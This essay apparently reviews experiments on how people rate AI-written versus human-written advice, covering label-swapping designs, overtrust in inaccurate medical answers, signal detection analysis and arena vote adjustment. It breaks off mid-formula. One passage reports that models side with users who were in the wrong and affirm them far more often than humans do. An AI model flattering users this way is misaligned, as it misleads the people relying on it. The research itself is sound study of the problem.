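Companies can blur the difference too. Peters reports that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient.

To find out whether Ruth really believes that the model feels for her, researchers would have to see whether she reasons and plans as if it did, and whether she gives up the idea when she sees evidence against it. Even a sincere denial might not show that she lacks the belief. Peters points out that someone can deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

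### When a trait inference is sound

A reply is some evidence of how a model usually responds, because training gives models fairly stable tendencies. Inferring an author's character from a text is therefore not always a bias. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts where an online community had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. A user who receives an agreeable reply can correctly conclude that the model tends to agree with people, but would be mistaken to conclude that it agreed because the user was right.

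Training is therefore a weaker objection to trait inferences than hidden instructions are. People whose parents taught them to be polite are still polite, and a model that training has made warm in tone will probably still be warm tomorrow. A hidden instruction is more like the exam question in Jones and Harris's experiment, because a developer can remove it and the behaviour may then disappear.

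A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an instruction should matter. Suppose half of all models are "warm", meaning they usually express sympathy without being told to. The table gives the chance that each kind of model opens its reply to Ruth with a sympathetic line, and what a reader should conclude after seeing one.

| Instruction to the model | Warm model writes the line | Other model writes the line | Chance that the model is warm |
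|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Express sympathy | 96% | 80% | 55% |
| Leave out sympathy | 30% | 2% | 94% |

A sympathetic line written without any instruction is good evidence that the model tends to be warm. Almost any model would write the line if told to express sympathy, so a reader who learns of such an instruction should move their estimate most of the way back to 50%. The line is the strongest evidence when the model writes it despite an instruction to leave it out. Jones and Harris's readers partly understood this last point. They thought a debater who wrote a balanced speech was more favourable to Castro if his adviser had told him to attack Castro than if he had been told to defend Castro.

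Even in the bottom row, the line is evidence only of a tendency to write sympathetic text. It doesn't show whether anything in the model is concerned for Ruth, and more sympathetic text from the same model would add little evidence. Competence is easier to infer soundly because other evidence can confirm it. For example, Bean and colleagues could check three models' diagnoses against doctors' lists.

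### Showing readers the instruction

A direct test for correspondence bias would adapt Jones and Harris's design. Researchers would have a model answer Ruth twice, once with an instruction to begin by acknowledging how the person feels and once with an instruction to give only practical advice. They would keep the suggestions the same in both replies. Half of the readers of each reply would also see the instruction behind it. All readers would rate how much the author knows, how much it cares and how well it understands Ruth.

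The difference in perceived care between the two replies should shrink when readers see the instructions. If it shrank by only half, as the gap in the Castro experiments did, that would suggest a bias, but the researchers would need to know how far it ought to shrink. They could find out by having the model answer many similar questions without either instruction. If the model nearly always opened with sympathy anyway, the instruction to do so would explain little of the sympathy in its reply, and readers would be right to keep thinking of the model as warm in tone.

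Ratings of knowledge should hardly change, because neither instruction mentions sleep. If they fell as well, seeing how the reply was made might simply have put readers off. Showing another group an irrelevant instruction, such as one to use British spelling, would help detect this. Some readers might also infer that the developer who wrote the instruction cares about users. That inference is reasonable, but it is about the company rather than the model, so the questions would have to distinguish the two.

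None of the AI experiments in this section showed readers the instruction behind a reply, so they cannot measure how far readers fail to allow for it. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with human and AI labels comes closest, but readers cannot learn from a label why a reply was written as it was. The experiment also gives a reason to measure persuasion as well as trait ratings, because readers trusted the AI-labelled replies less but were swayed by the flattery just as much. Seeing the instruction might similarly make the model seem less caring without making its advice less persuasive.

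## Which experiment separates the text from its supposed author?

Because blind raters can still guess who wrote a reply, hiding the author's name does not fully separate the text from its supposed author.

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, measured how closely guesses about authorship correlate with ratings. They took six letters from an advice column in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, each with its published answer by a mental health professional, and had GPT-4 write another answer to each. They gave the model 20 other columns to draw on and told it to imitate a professional psychologist. They then removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Forty-three clinicians, almost all of them psychologists, rated the unlabelled answers, guessed who had written each one and said which of each pair they preferred.

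Their guesses were right 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. But they gave much higher scores to the answers they attributed to an expert.

| Average rating out of 5 | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Rater guessed AI | Rater guessed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Sharing the person's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Understanding those feelings | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
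| Wanting to help | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

The clinicians preferred the answer they attributed to an expert 93.55% of the time. Franke Föyen and colleagues describe this as a share of participants, but no whole number of people out of 43 gives that percentage, so it is probably a share of comparisons. They conclude that clinicians are biased towards experts.

### Liking an answer can cause the guess

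A clinician who admires an answer may assume that a fellow professional wrote it, in which case the rating causes the guess. Or one feature of the answer could cause both the rating and the guess. For example, a perceptive remark about the letter-writer's marriage might make an answer better and also make it sound human. Either explanation would produce the same table as a bias towards experts.

Suppose the clinicians ignored authorship when they scored the answers, then assumed that the expert had written whichever one they liked more. They would almost always prefer the answer they attributed to the expert. They would also guess wrong whenever they liked the AI's answer more, so if they liked it more in slightly over half of the pairs, slightly under half of their guesses would be right. The results fit this explanation well. The AI's answers scored a little higher on average, and the clinicians'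 accuracy was a little under 50%.

Raters sometimes guess far better than this. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines. Three evaluators with different levels of experience recognised between 98.6% and 100% of ChatGPT's answers as AI. Those answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. The evaluators rated the physicians' answers higher, but they were not effectively blinded, so their opinion of ChatGPT could have contributed to the result.

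### Assigning the label at random

Researchers can separate the effect of the text from that of its supposed author by choosing at random what to tell each reader about who wrote it. If a coin toss determines whether someone sees the same model-written reply attributed to a sleep clinician or to a language model, that person's opinion of the reply cannot have influenced the label. With enough readers, the two groups will also be alike in other respects, so a clear difference between their average ratings must come from the label.

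Experiments that put different labels on a single text, like those by Reis and colleagues, measure the label's effect for that text but not whether people prefer the AI's words to a person's. A crossed design randomly assigns the text as well as the label. Ruth's raters would form four groups, each seeing either the model's reply or her colleague's, under either the model's name or her colleague's. Two groups would see a true label and two a false one.

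Drug researchers have faced a similar problem, because a drink can affect people both through its alcohol and through their belief that it contains alcohol. In the balanced placebo design, some people drink alcohol and others do not, and the researchers tell half of each group that they are drinking it. Alan Marlatt and colleagues used this design in 1973, offering people vodka and tonic or plain tonic in a supposed taste test. People drank more when they believed the drinks contained vodka, whether or not the drinks did. In an ordinary placebo trial, nobody takes the drug while believing they haven't, so the trial cannot show what the drug does when people don't expect it. In research on AI advice, the corresponding group would be people who read a model's text and believe that a person wrote it.

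Researchers developed a related method, the matched-guise technique, to study prejudice about languages and accents. In Montreal around 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners thought they were hearing different people, and both English and French speakers rated the English voices higher on many traits, including intelligence. Because each speaker had recorded both versions, a more pleasant voice could not explain the gap. The technique resembles a label experiment that uses a single text, except that changing the language also changed what listeners heard.

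### Physicians, a chatbot and swapped labels

The best-known crossed experiment on AI advice reuses texts from an earlier blind comparison. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer to answer strangers, and put each one to GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each unlabelled pair of replies. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons and rated it higher for quality (4.13 to 3.26 out of 5) and empathy (3.65 to 2.15). The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Length did not fully explain the preference, since evaluators still chose the chatbot in 62% of comparisons with the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The evaluators were co-authors of the article but did not know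 who had written each reply.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) randomly selected 65 of these questions and asked members of the public to imagine they were the patient. Each person read one question and one reply. The researchers told some people that a chatbot had written the reply and others that a physician had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The table gives the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

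| | Labelled "chatbot" | Labelled "physician" | Label's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.30 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Physicians' text | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Text's effect | 0.97 | 1.07 | |

The main results are simple averages and differences of these numbers:

**text effect = (0.97 + 1.07) ÷ 2 = 1.02**

**label effect = (0.35 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.30**

**interaction = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10**

When both had the same label, the chatbot's replies scored about a point higher than the physicians'. This text effect comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with busy volunteers on Reddit, who may write quite differently to their own patients. It combines all the differences between the texts, in both content and presentation, and Ruben and colleagues did not check whether the replies were medically accurate.

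Readers found the same words 0.30 points more empathetic when they were labelled as a physician's rather than a chatbot's. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so the physician label may have raised ratings, the chatbot label may have lowered them, or both. This label effect doesn't prove that readers made a mistake, since a physician's kind words may be better evidence of concern than a chatbot's.

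The physician label added 0.10 points more to the chatbot's text than to the physicians' own, but this interaction was not statistically significant. Ruben and colleagues conclude that the label had the same effect on both kinds of text, and that the text had the same effect under both labels. The evidence is too imprecise to show this. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the label could matter considerably more for one kind of text. These results are consistent with the equation that adds up substance, presentation and believed source, but do not confirm it.

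The four averages also show why an experiment with only truthful labels, or only swapped ones, could not measure how much of the gap came from the words. With every reply labelled correctly, it would have compared 3.30 with 2.58 and found a gap of 0.72, which is the text effect minus the label effect. With all the labels swapped, it would have compared 3.65 with 2.33 and found a gap of 1.32.

The other ratings followed the same pattern, though the label mattered more for some than for others.

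| Rating | Text effect | Label effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Quality of information | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Wanting a doctor to reply like this | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| How good the reply was | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The label affected readers' trust most and their judgements of quality least. This makes some sense, because readers can judge from the text whether a reply is informative but have more reason to consider the author when deciding whether to rely on it.

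These label effects are far smaller than the gaps in the Swedish study, where clinicians rated answers they attributed to an expert 1.70 points higher for sharing the person's feelings and 0.82 points higher for scientific quality. Clinicians may care more than the public about who wrote an answer, but such a large difference between the studies suggests that much of the Swedish pattern arose because clinicians attributed the answers they liked to experts.

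The size of the text effect is uncertain because Ruben and colleagues report inconsistent averages. In a simpler comparison, they give average empathy ratings of 3.25 for the chatbot's replies and 2.60 for the physicians', a gap of 0.65. In the table above, however, the chatbot's text scored at least 3.30 under either label and the physicians' text no more than 2.58. They do not explain the mismatch. The chatbot's advantage is clear in both analyses, but it may be closer to two-thirds of a point than to a full point.

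### What differed in the wording

Eleven trained students coded the replies for 13 verbal features, without knowing who had written them or that the study involved AI. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed, with the physicians averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and the chatbot 1.11 (d = 1.82). The chatbot's replies also showed more attention to what the patient had said (d = 1.57), used more collaborative language (d = 1.56), encouraged follow-up more (d = 1.44) and had a clearer structure (d = 1.38).

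Features that people might associate more directly with empathy differed less. The chatbot validated patients' feelings more often (d = 0.79) and offered more reassurance (d = 0.44). The two used about the same amount of medical jargon, and the physicians were slightly more inclined to tell patients what to do. The physicians' replies may have seemed cold mainly because they were short and sounded rushed.

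Replies with more validation, reassurance and similar features received higher empathy ratings, regardless of who wrote them. But these features are correlated with one another and with length, and nobody varied them separately. So the coding describes how the two sets of texts differed, but we can't tell from it which differences produced the one-point gap.

Chatbots newer than GPT-3.5 have also been rated above physicians on forums. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of Reddit users tagged as physicians. Assessors rated the physicians' replies significantly more negatively in every area except citing references. This is still an easy comparison for the chatbots, because the physicians were volunteers on Reddit.

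### The people left out of the analysis

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only 1,454. To stay in the sample, participants had to pass an attention question, summarise the patient's question accurately and correctly report who had supposedly written the reply. The remaining groups were very unequal in size.

| People analysed | Labelled "chatbot" | Labelled "physician" |
|---|---|---|
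| Chatbot's text | 246 | 475 |
| Physicians' text | 230 | 503 |
| Total | 476 | 978 |

Ruben and colleagues say they assigned people at random, but the main article gives the size of each group only after exclusions, when the physician-label group was about twice as large as the chatbot-label group. Chance could not have produced that split if both groups had started at the same size and lost the same share of people. Either the researchers assigned about twice as many people to the physician label, or people who saw the chatbot label failed the checks much more often. With equal assignment, each group would have started with about 1,242 people, and 79% of the physician-label group would have remained, compared with 38% of the chatbot-label group.

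Failure rates could quite plausibly differ between the two labels. The instructions said the question came from a forum called AskDocs, and one rating question asked how much participants would like a doctor to respond in this way. Someone who had missed the label would probably answer "physician", which was correct under one label and wrong under the other.

People do overlook this kind of information. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, participants recognised most of the statements. But the researchers estimated that participants had no memory of whether a statement came from one of the AI-written sites, and only a 12% chance of remembering this for the human-written sites. They hardly remembered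 individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. Ruben and colleagues' participants had only one label to remember, which should have been much easier.

Excluding people who miss the label can undo the random assignment, even though a label can hardly affect someone who never noticed it. Suppose the label has no effect on anyone. Half of the participants read carefully and rate the reply 3, while the other half skim, assume a physician wrote it and rate it 4. In the physician-label group, everyone identifies the label correctly, so the average is 3.5. In the chatbot-label group, the skimmers get the label wrong and are excluded, which leaves an average of 3. The analysis then shows a half-point label effect that does not exist. If the skimmers were the harsher raters, the same exclusions could hide a real effect.

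Dropping participants who fail a check on what they read can bias a result even when failure rates are similar across conditions. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment about the use of nuclear weapons. In two of its conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed the check. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first condition and 63.7% in the second, so dropping them would have removed different kinds of people from each. Aronow and colleagues show that such exclusions can bias a result in either direction, and they recommend comparing all participants by assigned condition, including those who failed. Researchers can still screen out careless participants if they do so before showing the label.

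This objection does little to weaken the text effect in Ruben and colleagues' experiment. The analysis kept 721 people who read the chatbot's text and 733 who read the physicians', so the text probably had little influence on who failed the checks. The objection is much more serious for the label effect, because exclusions could have created or hidden a difference of 0.30. Reis and colleagues also found lower empathy ratings under an AI label, with far fewer exclusions, so the label effect is more believable than it would be from Ruben and colleagues' comparison alone.

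### When readers doubt the label

Someone who correctly reports a label may still not believe it. If disbelievers give the same rating whichever label they see, the measured effect is diluted in a simple way:

**measured label effect = effect of believing the label × share of readers who believe it**

For example, if believing that a physician wrote the reply adds 0.4 points, and a quarter of readers do not believe what they are told about the author, the measured effect will be 0.3. Ruben and colleagues' check asked readers who had supposedly written the reply, so it could not detect such doubts.

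False labels are probably harder to believe than true ones when the text resembles its real source. People who often use chatbots might doubt that one wrote a curt 50-word reply. In the extreme case, readers would always know the real author. The crossed design would then find no label effect, and with Ruben and colleagues' averages the text effect would fall to 0.72, the same gap as with truthful labels. Accurate guessing can therefore spoil a crossed experiment as well as a blind one.

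*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people found replies more empathetic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. But people gave the human-labelled replies lower ratings if they suspected AI had helped write them. The label caused the first result. The second result has the same weakness as the Swedish study, because a bland reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

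Removing people who doubt the label, as Ballot and colleagues did in their experiment on conspiracy beliefs, brings back the problem of unequal groups. It is safer to keep everyone, ask about belief only after they have rated the reply, and report how many were doubtful. The result then measures the effect of showing people a label, which is what a website or regulator considering one would want to know. It probably understates the effect of sincerely believing that a machine wrote the advice.

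### One reply or two, and how many texts

The evaluators in Ayers and colleagues' study read both replies together, while Ruben and colleagues' participants saw only one. Seeing two replies side by side gives raters a common standard, but it can also magnify differences they would otherwise barely notice. A 52-word reply may seem adequate until a longer one appears next to it. If the replies are labelled, a side-by-side comparison also makes it obvious that the researchers are comparing humans with AI, and some people may adjust their answers to look fair.

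The gap in empathy was 1.50 points in the side-by-side study and 1.02 in the crossed experiment, as one would expect if direct comparison magnifies differences. But the gap in quality hardly changed, at 0.87 and 0.91. The two studies also used different raters, so they cannot show how much the format matters. Which format is better depends on what the researchers want to know. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees a single answer, whereas Ruth has two replies and may well compare them.

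Researchers also need enough texts. The Swedish study used only six letters, and one columnist had written four of the six expert answers, so the clinicians were to a large extent comparing GPT-4 with one person. More raters would not have solved this. If the AI's lead varied from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average lead over six letters would have a margin of error of about half a point, however many clinicians rated each answer. With 65 letters, the margin would fall to about 0.15.

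Ruben and colleagues used 65 questions, and their statistics appear to treat questions rather than people as the units of analysis. This makes it more reasonable to expect similar results for other questions from the same forum. They report that the text accounted for 60% of the relevant variation in empathy ratings and the label for 17%, both large effects. But averaging the ratings for each question removes much of the disagreement between raters, so these percentages would be lower if calculated from individual people's ratings. They are therefore not evidence that the label mattered more here than in Reis and colleagues' experiments, where its effect was small by the usual convention.

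### True, false and missing labels

Adding an unlabelled group to a crossed design helps distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for experts, as a 2026 experiment on financial advice did. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce* are almost certainly two analyses of this experiment, because both describe 285 US adults with an average age of 39.76, the same incomes and habits of AI use, and the same 1,140 ratings. The preference for expert-style advice that appears in both therefore counts as one finding.

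Each participant rated advice on four financial problems. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the AI-style advice, and the researchers then wrote expert-style and online community versions with the same facts, figures and recommendations. Of the participants, 100 saw labels that matched the style, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw labels that did not match. Even when an expert label matched the style, it was not literally true, because the researchers had written the advice.

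*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* concludes that correct labels made little difference and false ones distorted people's judgement, but its figures show a less sharp contrast. Compared with no label, correct labels raised ratings of how well the AI-style advice fitted the person's situation by d = 0.40, and false labels by d = 0.42. Ratings of overall quality rose by 0.31 with correct labels and 0.42 with false ones, and only the second increase was statistically significant. A reader who believes a label cannot react to its being false, so which source the label names matters more than whether it is correct.

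*Trustworthy FinAInce* groups the ratings by that named source. Compared with no label, an expert label raised ratings of overall quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while an AI label made no significant difference. This looks more like people favouring experts than penalising AI, in line with the research on persuasive writing. The result is not conclusive, because some people in the unlabelled group may already have suspected that an AI wrote the advice, in which case an AI label would have changed little.

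The experiment also gives only weak support to the idea that labels matter most for AI-style advice. That idea rests on a descriptive comparison between an expert label and no label, and only about half of the 93 people in the false-label group saw AI-style advice under an expert label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* found no sign in its formal tests that the effect of a label depended on the style. The other analysis found two significant interactions between style and label, but it tested 40, and chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. A sample of 285 could easily miss a modest interaction, so these results don't rule one out.

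### The cost of false labels

A crossed design normally requires researchers to deceive participants. Someone who reads a chatbot's medical reply under a physician's name may go on trusting it, so researchers need to tell participants the truth at the end, as they did in the financial-advice experiment. Ruben and colleagues argue that clinics have an ethical duty to tell patients when a chatbot has helped write a reply, even though their results suggest that patients would then find it less empathetic.

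Deception can also make later experiments less reliable, because many participants come from websites where they take part in many studies. People who have learned that earlier labels were false have good reason to doubt the next one.

Researchers could avoid false labels by using advice that both sources gave. A sleep clinician and a language model would probably both tell Ruth to get up at the same time every morning, and researchers could truthfully attribute that sentence to either. But this works only for short, standard advice, not for a long, sympathetic reply like the one Ruth received from the model.

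## How can a study tell better content from better presentation?

Ruben and colleagues' crossed experiment showed that people preferred the chatbot's text itself, but it did not show whether they preferred its content or its presentation. Researchers can try to separate the two by rewriting the texts, using answers they already know to be right or wrong, or adjusting the ratings statistically.

### Swapping the styles

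Suppose an editor rewrites the colleague's reply to Ruth in the model's style, adding a sympathetic first line and headings but keeping its two suggestions. The editor then rewrites the model's reply as a plain message like one a colleague might send, removing the sympathy and headings but keeping all seven suggestions. With the originals, this gives four versions.

Sleep clinicians who don't know who wrote each version then list everything it tells Ruth to do, along with the reasons and warnings it gives. If the lists for two versions of the same advice differ, the editor has changed the substance and has to redo the edit. Confidence is the hardest feature to handle, because changing "this might help" to "this will help" alters the claim as well as the tone.

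Four groups of raters then score one version each, without labels. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Plain style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's two suggestions | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Model's seven suggestions | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The original replies still score 4.0 and 5.0. Putting either set of suggestions in the model's style adds 0.8 points, while using the model's suggestions in either style adds only 0.2. Most of the model's one-point lead would therefore come from presentation.

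In a real study, the effect of style may depend on the content, in which case no single figure would describe it. The model's seven suggestions are hard to follow in a single paragraph, so the plain version of its advice might score only 3.8. Headings do little for the colleague's two suggestions, so the model's style might raise the score for that advice only to 4.3. The style would then add 1.2 points to the model's advice and 0.3 to the colleague's.

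Rewriting can also make a text worse, because an editor imitating an unfamiliar style may write awkwardly. This would lower the scores of both swapped versions. To guard against it, the editor can also rewrite each original in its own style, so that all four versions are rewrites. The study would also need many pairs of replies, for the same reason that six newspaper letters were too few in the Swedish experiment.

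None of the experiments described so far tested all four combinations. The financial-advice experiment came close with its three styles, but all of its advice started with a language model, so it could not compare a human's recommendations with a model's.

### Answers that doctors had checked

A study can also use answers of known quality and check whether raters notice the difference. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a language model write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowd workers, experts and other language models judge them. They found a bias in how these judges treated answers with factual errors.

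The best-known medical study of this kind is *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025), with 300 participants, 100 for each of three experiments. The earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They picked 30 of each, along with 30 doctors' answers.

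In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time. In the second, 96 people rated ten answers each without being told the source. They rated validity as yes or no and everything else on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
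| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher on all three measures, but those differences could be due to chance. People were about equally willing to follow the doctors' advice and either kind of AI advice.

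Clarity might explain these results, because people found both kinds of AI answer much easier to understand. At least some of the doctors wrote carelessly. One answer, about taping fingers for American football, misspells "circulation" and drops letters from other words. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors contribute to such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful, not to write the best answer they could. Length does not explain the results, because the doctors' answers were slightly longer, averaging 47 words against 44 and 40 for the two kinds of AI answer.

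"Low accuracy" also covers a wide range of answers. An answer fell into this group if one physician said "yes" and the other three said "maybe", so some of the answers that people trusted may have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong. The study shows that people trusted answers that doctors had doubts about, which is less alarming than trusting answers that doctors had rejected.

The physicians who set this standard may have been biased. Three of them rated both the doctors' and the AI's answers, knowing the source of each, and scored the AI's significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference on any of these measures. The two groups of physicians may have had different standards for other reasons. But if knowing the source made the first group stricter, some of the "low accuracy" answers were better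 than the name implies. Anyone who builds a set of right and wrong answers should hide the source from the experts as well as from the raters.

The study also had no set of doctors' answers sorted by accuracy. It can therefore show how well people distinguished more accurate AI answers from less accurate ones, but not whether they would have spotted the same errors more easily in answers written in a doctor's style.

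GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models still write answers that are relevant but wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that legal experts had checked. The best model chose the right option in 90.5% of multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers. Correctness and relevance to the question were negatively correlated (−0.46). The models had no internet access, so users who let a model search would probably get better answers. But researchers can still use current models to produce plausible wrong answers for experiments like Shekar and colleagues'.

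### More lenient, or less able to tell?

Raters who accept too much bad advice may be worse at telling good advice from bad, or they may be about as good at it but have a lower standard for accepting advice. Signal detection theory measures the ability and the standard separately.

In signal detection theory, each reply gives the rater an impression of how sound it is. Sound replies give a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The rater accepts every reply whose impression is above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and unsound replies, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means the rater is lenient.

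Researchers can calculate both from the shares of sound and unsound replies that raters accept:

**d′ = z(share of sound accepted) − z(share of unsound accepted)**

**c = −½ × [z(share of sound accepted) + z(share of unsound accepted)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose raters accept 80% of sound advice and 40% of unsound advice when the advice is written in a human style. The z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so the sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and the criterion is −½ × (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. Suppose they accept 90% of sound advice and 58% of unsound advice when it is written in an AI style. The z values are then 1.28 and 0.20, so the sensitivity is 1.08 and the criterion is −0.74.

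So these raters are more lenient towards replies in the AI style and accept many more bad ones, but they are no worse at telling good replies from bad. The bottom row of the table shows what the results would look like if they had become worse at it. The column for correct decisions assumes that half of the replies are sound.

| Advice | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Correct decisions |
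|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human style | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 70% |
| AI style, raters more lenient | 90% | 58% | 1.1 | −0.74 | 66% |
| AI style, raters less able to tell | 80% | 70% | 0.3 | −0.68 | 55% |

Raters accept 74% of all AI-style replies in the middle row and 75% in the bottom row. Researchers could hardly distinguish the two rows by acceptance rate alone, so they also need to know which replies were sound.

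The remedy also depends on which problem raters have. Lenient raters still tend to give better replies better scores, so a stricter standard for AI-style advice would correct their leniency. Raters who have become less able to tell better replies from worse ones need more information, such as a source they can check, because no cut-off will separate the replies well.

Leniency may be sensible. If 90% of the AI-style replies were sound, the lenient raters would make the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 78% for raters who kept the stricter standard. But this comparison weights every mistake equally. When bad advice could put someone in hospital and rejecting good advice would do little harm, a stricter standard is worth the extra wrong rejections.

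We can't tell from the acceptance figures why raters are more lenient toward polished replies. Raters may deliberately set a lower bar for them, or surface cues may make every polished reply seem about 0.45 standard deviations sounder. The percentages would be the same either way. Steyvers and colleagues' results for length look more like leniency than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since longer explanations raised confidence in both.

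Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study judged 95% of the more accurate AI answers and 87% of the less accurate ones to be valid. If these figures are treated as acceptance rates, sensitivity was about 0.5, meaning people were not very good at telling the answers apart, and the criterion was about −1.4, meaning they were very lenient. These estimates are rough because they pool people with different standards and treat "maybe accurate" answers as unsound.

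### Bad reasoning under a human name

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a real loss of the ability to tell sound reasoning from unsound. They kept the style the same and changed only the label. Each of the 505 American participants read 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One of the fallacious comments argued that people in Nepal should keep their tradition of fearing snakes because the fear had saved lives for so long. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four labels or to no label.

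| Label | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

If the human label had only made people lenient, it should have raised the ratings of sound comments too. Those ratings hardly changed, while comments with a fallacy were rated almost a full point higher. The ratings of sound comments could still have risen on the five-point scale, although some people may have been unwilling to give a short news comment more than a 4, which meant "mostly logically accurate".

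People who saw a label naming a human as the main author also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes compared with about 28 for the others. Nahar and colleagues think these participants relied on the label and read less carefully. The participants were still about as confident in their ratings as those who saw the other labels.

The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so participants do not seem to have judged comments more harshly because of it. People had written all the comments with help from an AI, so the true label was "Human with AI assistance". That label made participants much worse at spotting bad reasoning.

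A shift of almost a point is far larger than the label effects in the medical advice experiments, so the size of the effect needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The comments were also opinions about the news, and people may read more carefully when they intend to follow advice. Even expert annotators often disagreed about comments in this collection, so the fallacies were not always obvious.

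Shekar and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their third experiment, which randomly labelled the medical answers. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor instead of an AI, but the doctor label had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. The researchers conclude that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. But 100 people divided among three labels is a small sample for that conclusion, and an effect can be significant for one set of answers and not for another even when the two effects are about the same size.

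Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. Gemini distinguished sound from unsound comments best of the three, rating the sound ones 1.17 to 1.34 points higher. People who saw no label did slightly better, with a gap of 1.47 points, but those who saw the human label did far worse than Gemini.

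### Adjusting the votes for style

Researchers who already have thousands of ratings can try to remove the effect of style with statistics. Many such ratings come from websites known as arenas, where a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The usual way to turn these votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β:

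**P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)**

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Two equally strong models should therefore each win half of the votes. To adjust for style, researchers add a term for each feature they have measured:

**P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)**

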